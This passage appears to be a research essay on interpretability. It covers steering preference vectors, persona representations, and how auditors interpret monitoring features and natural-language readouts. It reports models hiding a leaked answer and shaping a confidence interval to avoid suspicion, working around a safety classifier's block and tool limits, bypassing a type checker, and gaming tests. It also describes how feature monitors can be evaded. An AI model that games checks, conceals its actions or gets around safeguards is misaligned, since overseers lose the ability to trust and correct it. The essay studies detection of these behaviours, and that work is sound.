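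Steering failed on Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences even better than Gemma's. Steering affected Qwen's choices about one fifteenth as much as Gemma's, and making it up to 40 times stronger did not help. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen may respond less to steering because it sends different tokens through different parts of the network.

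Another possible reason is that the best direction for reading a concept need not be the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied directions of the form

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activity for two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews. $\Sigma$ records how much the activity varies within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is large, the direction is close to the plain difference $\Delta\mu$. When it is small, the direction avoids parts of the activity that vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

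Suppose that liked tasks differ from disliked ones by (3, 1) on average, and that the two numbers vary independently within each group, with variances of 9 and 0.25. With $\lambda$ near zero, the direction is proportional to (3/9, 1/0.25), or about (0.33, 4). It points almost entirely along the second number because that number is less noisy, even though the first differs three times as much between liked and disliked tasks. If later layers use the first number to choose, steering along this direction will do little.

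Sadeghi and Becker compared directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the plain difference than those that worked best for reading the concept. Ridge regression adjusts for noise in a similar way to the best reading directions, so the Qwen experiment may have used a direction that was good for reading preferences but poor for changing them. But the same method worked very well on Gemma, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

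### Preference or obedience?

The Kross prompt tells Gemma what to like, so the vector might represent compliance with the prompt rather than preference. Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make Kross choose harmless tasks, against the prompt. If adding the vector only made the model more obedient, it would push Kross towards the harmful task whichever task they steered.

This argument rules out a general increase in obedience, but the vector could still represent "this task fits my instructions". Adding it to a harmless task would then make that task seem to match the prompt. The transfer to characters trained into Llama's weights counts against this interpretation too, because no prompt described those characters. The original probe also came from an Assistant without a persona prompt.

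Prompts with conflicting instructions provide further evidence. A prompt saying that the character loves mathematics but hates cheese does not settle how much the character will like a mathematics problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's scores still correlated with changes in the model's choices, at 0.86 and 0.88 in two sets of tests. The vector therefore seems to reflect how the model resolves the conflict. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out every explanation based on instructions or task salience.

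### Approving and agreeing

The vector might also represent something broader than preference. True claims score higher on it than false ones, and the order reverses when Gemma plays a compulsive liar. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) found a similar overlap by starting from opinions. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and computed the direction along which its activity varied most across statements. The model's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.89 with its answers.

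The same direction separated positive words from negative ones and true claims from false ones. Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis, because it seems to represent both what is good and what the model agrees with. When the model judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, the position of its activity along this axis had a correlation of 0.995 with the position along a direction derived from those judgments alone. The two directions could still differ substantially, because when one pattern dominates the model's activity, quite different directions can give almost the same readings.

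Steering gives stronger evidence. Steering along the axis affected choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana", so it does more than favour one answer position. It also affected the model's reasoning: the model argued that "i" comes before "h" when steered towards the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary. Lu and colleagues found similar effects in eight models.

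If the preference vector overlaps with this axis, that would help explain why subtracting the vector made Gemma invent ethical problems. The overlap would also limit what the vector shows about motivation. Agreeing that a statement is true does not involve wanting anything, so if one direction is used for both agreement and preference, something else must make the model act on its approval. In the choice experiments, the instruction to pick a task and complete it may have done this.

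### Representations that reverse during a conversation

Truth can also be relative to the character a model is playing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded Gemma's activity as it processed answers to general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, and trained a probe to separate the true answers from the false ones. They included examples in which a user declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so that the probe would not simply learn which answer the model was supposed to give.

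Lampinen and colleagues then replayed conversations in which the model comes to say that it is conscious, or that it is a god. Answers to general questions kept their usual scores, but on questions about the conversation's topic, false answers came to score as true and true ones as false. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. The researchers think this reflects the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in its beliefs.

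For most of these conversations, the researchers pasted in scripts from elsewhere as though they were Gemma's own replies. A conversation that Gemma produced itself had similar effects. Scores changed much less when the model's reply was an explicit science-fiction story, such as one about a civilisation inside the sun. Being cast in a role seems to matter more than reading or writing about the same ideas, although the researchers tested only a few stories and conversations.

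Such reversals could happen because the direction always means "true according to the current character" and the claims change position along it, or because the direction's meaning changes. The preference vector fits the first explanation, since adding it to a task made every character tested more likely to choose that task.

Lampinen and colleagues found that the effect of a related direction, which predicts whether the model will answer "yes", can change during a conversation. Adding it made "yes" more likely at the start of a conversation about chakras and less likely at the end. In a conversation about consciousness, its effect stayed the same. Researchers therefore have to check a direction's effect in the context where they want to use it.

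Role-play does not always change what a model represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and tested claims those figures would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. On a scale where typical falsehoods score 0 and typical truths score 1, fine-tuning the model on examples of a character's answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28.

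The roles did have some effect, because false claims the character would have believed scored higher than similar ones the character would have rejected. But when challenged, the model defended the character's false beliefs only 14 percent of the time, while the misaligned model defended false claims 56 percent of the time. Two models can therefore both speak in character even though the character has changed one model's internal representations much more than the other's.

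### Whose preference would it be?

If the preferences belonged to Gemma as a whole, they would contradict each other, because Gemma ranks harmful requests below harmless ones as the Assistant and above them as Kross. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin, who also worked on the preference vector, consider three better candidates for what has a model's mental states, if anything does.

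A virtual instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Beckmann and Butlin argue that attention connects different moments of a conversation much more richly than the transcript does. For example, when Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a feature for the ordinary word "rabbit" became active before the line began and served as a plan, which attention carried forward until the model wrote "starving rabbit".

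On this view, when a conversation turns the Assistant into another character, the mind stays the same but its preferences change. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain, but who is usually thought to have remained the same person.

Another candidate for what counts as one mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. Each mind would then have a coherent set of values, so the Assistant and the character who replaces it would be different individuals. The drawback is that the new mind begins with access to plans and beliefs its predecessor formed.

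The third is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona's behaviour in any conversation. The same Assistant would then be present in thousands of conversations at once, although no memories connect them. This view also depends on personas being distinct rather than shading gradually into one another, and there is only limited evidence that they are.

The preference vector is some evidence for the two persona views, since only a persona has a consistent ranking of tasks. If the third view is right, the Assistant and Kross would share part of their machinery, but whatever makes some tasks score higher than others would be specific to each.

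But prompting a model to play Kross may not create a second persona. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower and leave the underlying persona in place. Gemma sometimes refused to play Kross, as we would expect if the Assistant were still present. In that case, the vector's transfer among prompted characters would show only that one persona can evaluate tasks from several points of view. The fine-tuned sadist is a better candidate for a separate persona, and it shared almost nothing with the Assistant. That test used Qwen, so fine-tuning Gemma to be a sadist would show whether the difference comes from the model or from how deeply the character is established.

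Gilg and colleagues did not find that the probes' errors were especially biased towards the Assistant's preferences, as one might expect if the Assistant underlay every role. After they accounted for the character that supplied the training data and the one they were predicting, the errors resembled the mathematician's preferences at least as much as the Assistant's. The model could still have hidden preferences unlike those of any character they tested.

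In the early report, a probe trained on Gemma's activations before post-training still predicted the finished Assistant's preferences on new topics, with a correlation of 0.63. This is puzzling because a model at that stage is not a plausible agent. The pre-trained model may already represent what the current character values. Or it may have only descriptive features that correlate with value, which post-training later connects to choice.

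Beckmann and Butlin also tested whether a persona stays active while a model reads. In Qwen 3 32B, they measured a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, during a conversation that leads the model to claim consciousness. When they held the model near the Assistant end of this direction as it wrote, the direction's activity during the user's messages barely changed. They suggest that the model uses the direction to represent the user while it reads and its own character while it writes.

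The character nevertheless carried over from one reply to the next. When researchers moved the stored activity for the model's earlier replies towards the Assistant and then asked the model ten times who it was, it answered "language model" every time. Without the change, it answered "ghost in the machine" every time. A model can therefore return to a character's point of view by retrieving it from its earlier replies, even if nothing keeps that point of view active while the model reads.

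## What may an auditor conclude when such a feature fires?

In an experiment, researchers decide what the model reads, which character it plays and which features to change, but an auditor often starts with a transcript in which a feature has fired and has to work out why. The Claude Mythos Preview system card explains how Anthropic dealt with many such transcripts after monitoring the model's training.

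### From a feature to a flagged transcript

Anthropic started from a list of concepts that included reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and awareness of being evaluated. An automated system built pairs of contrasting examples, which the researchers used to find SAE features that matched the concepts. They added other features that had stood out in individual transcripts. At intervals during post-training, they sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activity in each one. They flagged a transcript if a feature's peak was higher than in about 99 percent of the transcripts in a calibration set.

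A Claude model first set aside the transcripts in which Mythos Preview was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. The researchers then filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour and read the worst ones themselves. This procedure uses context-general features to find candidates and the rest of the transcript to tell reading from acting, so it doesn't require act-specific features.

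In one flagged episode, a model working in a web browser decided that its tools could not complete the task, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" fired as it did so. In another episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while it was considering this workaround. Like the feature for unsafe code, this one more likely represented a reason against the act than an attraction to it.

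### The leaked answer

An early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted this answer without disclosing the leak. It also widened its confidence interval, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

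No concerning feature was active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the leak was accidental. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and possessing privileged information fired strongly. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation fired as the model chose the interval.

The lack of activity before the leak is stronger evidence than a missing feature usually is, because the dictionary did contain features for this sort of conduct. But it does not prove the search was innocent. In Gemma's word tasks, the features active on a completed step differed from those active just before it. A cheating feature might likewise fire only once there is cheating to recognise.

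The activity after the leak is also ambiguous, because by then the text contained a forbidden answer and the model was writing about it. When the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional, features for "theft rationalization" and "just following orders" fired. Anthropic suggests that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But if the search was an accident, the excuse was partly true, and a feature for excuses may fire on honest ones too. The clearest evidence that the model meant to hide the leak is what it wrote about the confidence interval.

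### Four readings of a firing

An auditor who sees the cheating feature fire could draw any of four conclusions, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Reading | What it means in this case | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The topic is present | The text concerns forbidden information | The firing itself, if the label is right |
| The model recognises its act as being of that kind | It represents its own use of the answer as cheating | The feature fires on the act even where the text does not mention cheating |
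| The model intends the act | It is set on using the answer | It plans the act, and removing the feature beforehand makes the act less likely |
| The model wants the outcome | It wants what cheating would bring, such as a high score | It switches to another method if this one stops working |

Another episode in the system card shows how recognition can go beyond topic. A safety classifier blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned to leave a place in the script where the user could add the flag later. As it wrote a comment explaining this, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, although the comment mentioned none of them. The more natural explanation is that the model represented its plan as a way around the check, but the features may instead have been responding to the earlier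 block, which was still in the context.

Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the circumvention and not a belief that circumvention was wrong. Other evidence suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. The model meant to leave a gap in the script, but it could do so without meaning to break a rule, just as someone can knowingly cut across private land believing that the owner doesn't mind.

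A model can also intend the same act for different reasons. If it uses a leaked answer, it may want to score well, satisfy the user or just finish the task. Its developers would need to respond differently in each case, but a feature for cheating could be active in all three. So could a feature that fires across many kinds of exploitation, such as Feature 30277.

### How often would a flag be right?

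Suppose that a model pursues a forbidden objective in 1 of every 10,000 transcripts, and that a feature catches 80 percent of those transcripts but also fires on 1 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented. The probability that a flagged transcript involves pursuit is then

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.0001}{0.8\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.9999}\approx 0.008$$

or about 0.8 percent. The table shows the same calculation for a million transcripts, followed by a sorting step that removes 95 percent of the false flags.

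| | Pursuit | No pursuit | Share involving pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Left after sorting | 80 | 500 | 14% |

A flag multiplies the odds of pursuit by 80, so the feature is very informative, but most flags are still false because pursuit is so rare. Sorting helps a great deal, but six out of seven remaining transcripts still involve no pursuit, even on the optimistic assumption that sorting never discards a real case. If it discarded a quarter of the flagged real cases, only 11 percent of the remaining transcripts would involve pursuit, and the auditor would have found only 60 of the 100 real cases.

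A threshold at the 99th percentile for a single feature wrongly flags roughly 1 percent of innocent transcripts, provided that the monitored transcripts resemble the calibration set. Monitoring more features produces more false flags. With 20 features that fire independently, about 18 percent of innocent transcripts would cross at least one threshold.

An auditor needs evidence that does not fail for the same reasons as the feature to get from 14 percent to a confident conclusion. A further test that kept all 80 real cases and removed 95 percent of the false ones would raise the figure to 76 percent. A second feature that responds to the same words would add much less. The feature's flags are also more reliable where pursuit is more common. If an auditor looks only at runs with suspiciously good results, and 1 in 100 of those involves pursuit, a flag is right 45 percent of the time before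 any further test.

### When the expected feature does not fire

In the example, the feature misses 20 of the 100 real cases. If misses were random, a model that pursued the objective often enough would eventually activate the feature, but some models might pursue it without ever activating the feature. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes relying on a conflict between what a model does and what it believes is right can miss a model trained to see its harmful behaviour as good.

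Feature labels may also be unreliable. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a game in which lying helped models achieve their goals. Features automatically labelled "deception" rarely fired when models lied strategically, and steering more than 100 deception-related features failed to stop the lying. In a separate insider-trading test, patterns across unlabelled features separated deceptive replies from compliant ones. Feature activity can therefore contain information about deception even when the features an auditor would check are inactive.

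A percentile threshold can miss gaming if the transcripts used to calibrate it also contain gaming. Suppose that a model games its grader in 5 percent of transcripts, both in the calibration set and in later training, and that the cheating feature is most active in those transcripts. A threshold that flags only the top 1 percent would miss four-fifths of the gaming. An auditor can avoid this by calibrating on transcripts known to contain no gaming.

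Anthropic notes that it never used feature activity directly as a training signal. That seems wise if auditors want to keep relying on the features, because penalising a model whenever its cheating feature fires could teach it to cheat without activating the feature.

### Testing rival explanations

A flag that has a one-in-seven chance of being right is a good reason to investigate further. *Model Incrimination* (Singh et al., 2026) develops a method, called model forensics, for finding out why a model did something alarming. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations. They then change the prompt or the environment so that the explanations predict different behaviour. Nobody can directly check a model's true motive, so investigators rely on independent experiments that support the same explanation.

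*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by the same researchers, defines misalignment as a model knowing that an action violates the user's intent and taking it anyway. It calls the action a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the model knew it was violating the user's intent, as well as evidence of its motive.

In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to set up a type checker, which looks for a common kind of coding error, and then commit a file to a software library. The library already had many type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. In 13 percent of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by bypassing the checker instead of fixing the errors. In its reasoning, it often remarked on how much work the errors would take to fix.

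If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it mistakenly thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when the researchers described the situation in the third person, but it never did. Singh and colleagues conclude that Kimi tends to prefer less effort. They obtained this evidence about the model's preferences without using any features.

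They were less successful at finding out whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work, expecting that a model that knew would prefer a narrow review that would miss the workaround. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating, but it may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up what it had done. If a policy-violation feature fired during the workaround, but not when the user had allowed workarounds, that would be some evidence that Kimi recognised the violation.

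A change that stops the behaviour does not always reveal the motive. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. The instructions asked for code that followed the specification, but also said that the work would be accepted when all tests passed. Five models cheated in 88 percent of these runs. When the researchers added one sentence stating which requirement came first, no model cheated in 280 matching runs, and in 279 of them the model left the test failing and reported the conflict.

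The models' response to the added sentence shows that their tendency to seek a passing result was too weak to override a clear instruction. But ambiguity cannot fully explain the original cheating, because two Claude models received the same ambiguous instructions and followed the specification. The other five evidently had a stronger tendency to aim for what the tests measured.

Investigations of this kind take a lot of work, and researchers need to save the files the model worked on as well as the transcript so that they can reproduce the incident. Investigating all 10,079 flagged transcripts in the example would be impractical, but 580 might be manageable. Model forensics therefore depends on a filter with few false alarms.

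### Do readouts in words separate describing from pursuing?

A feature's label is usually a short phrase, such as "avoiding suspicion". It doesn't specify who is avoiding suspicion or whether they intend to. A full sentence could. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to produce such sentences. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation, and training makes the average of

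$$\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

as small as possible, where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals. The readouts often get details wrong while getting the theme right. For example, given a passage about a dynasty, a readout may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

Anthropic used an early form of this method on Mythos Preview. One readout during the data-leak episode was "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth", which expresses an intention in a way no feature label did. The evidence that the model considered its workaround for the permissions flag legitimate also came from readouts.

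However, a readout might only paraphrase the surrounding text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this objection, known as text inversion, and gives evidence that it is not always true. Researchers had trained models to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the readouts contained the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. But in the data-leak episode, Mythos Preview was already reasoning in writing about how to avoid suspicion, so text inversion remains a plausible explanation for that readout.

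A harder test is whether a readout can distinguish a true account from a similar false one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, scored each account by how closely the activation reconstructed from it matched the real one. The true account scored higher than accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" replaced with "copyright", only 60.2 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing given the standard error of 6.7 points.

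"The model is reading about cheating" and "the model is planning to cheat" share most of their content. Denamganaï tested only claims that someone could check against the conversation, so readouts could be more or less accurate on claims about plans. An auditor should still be wary of relying on the one phrase, such as "planning to", that makes a readout about an intention.

Readouts have also done poorly at explaining what causes behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours from ordinary use and changed the prompts to find their causes. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked another model to predict from a transcript whether a proposed change would affect the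 behaviour. Giving that model readouts, SAE features or a tool that answers questions about activations did not improve its predictions. The readouts usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they linked the two causally for only 0.6 percent of the claims in which the change mattered.

Earlier results were more encouraging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that readouts helped auditing agents identify the root cause of misbehaviour in Anthropic's original model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues based their Llama version on this model. But Anthropic had deliberately trained the objective into the model, and readouts may be less useful for behaviour that arises naturally.

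Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar contrast within one small model, Qwen3-8B. When the model invented records because a tool was broken, readouts sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that it recognised the fabrication. In another test, they gave the model a misleading hint and asked a judge to decide from a readout whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither training beyond an early stage nor better readout methods improved the judge's performance. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, readouts are poorly suited to identifying what a model wants, since wanting an outcome is largely a matter of what one would do if circumstances changed.

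But an auditor can use a readout to design an intervention. Before Claude Opus 4.6 began writing a line to rhyme with "grab it", its readout mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the readout to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". So the readout reflected a plan that affected what the model wrote.

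An auditor could try the same at the point where Mythos Preview chose its confidence interval, rewriting the readout so that the aim was to report the leak. If the model then reported it, the steering might only have created a new inclination to do so. As an independent check, the auditor could rerun the episode and give the model permission to use the leaked answer. A model that had widened the interval to avoid suspicion would then have no reason to widen it.
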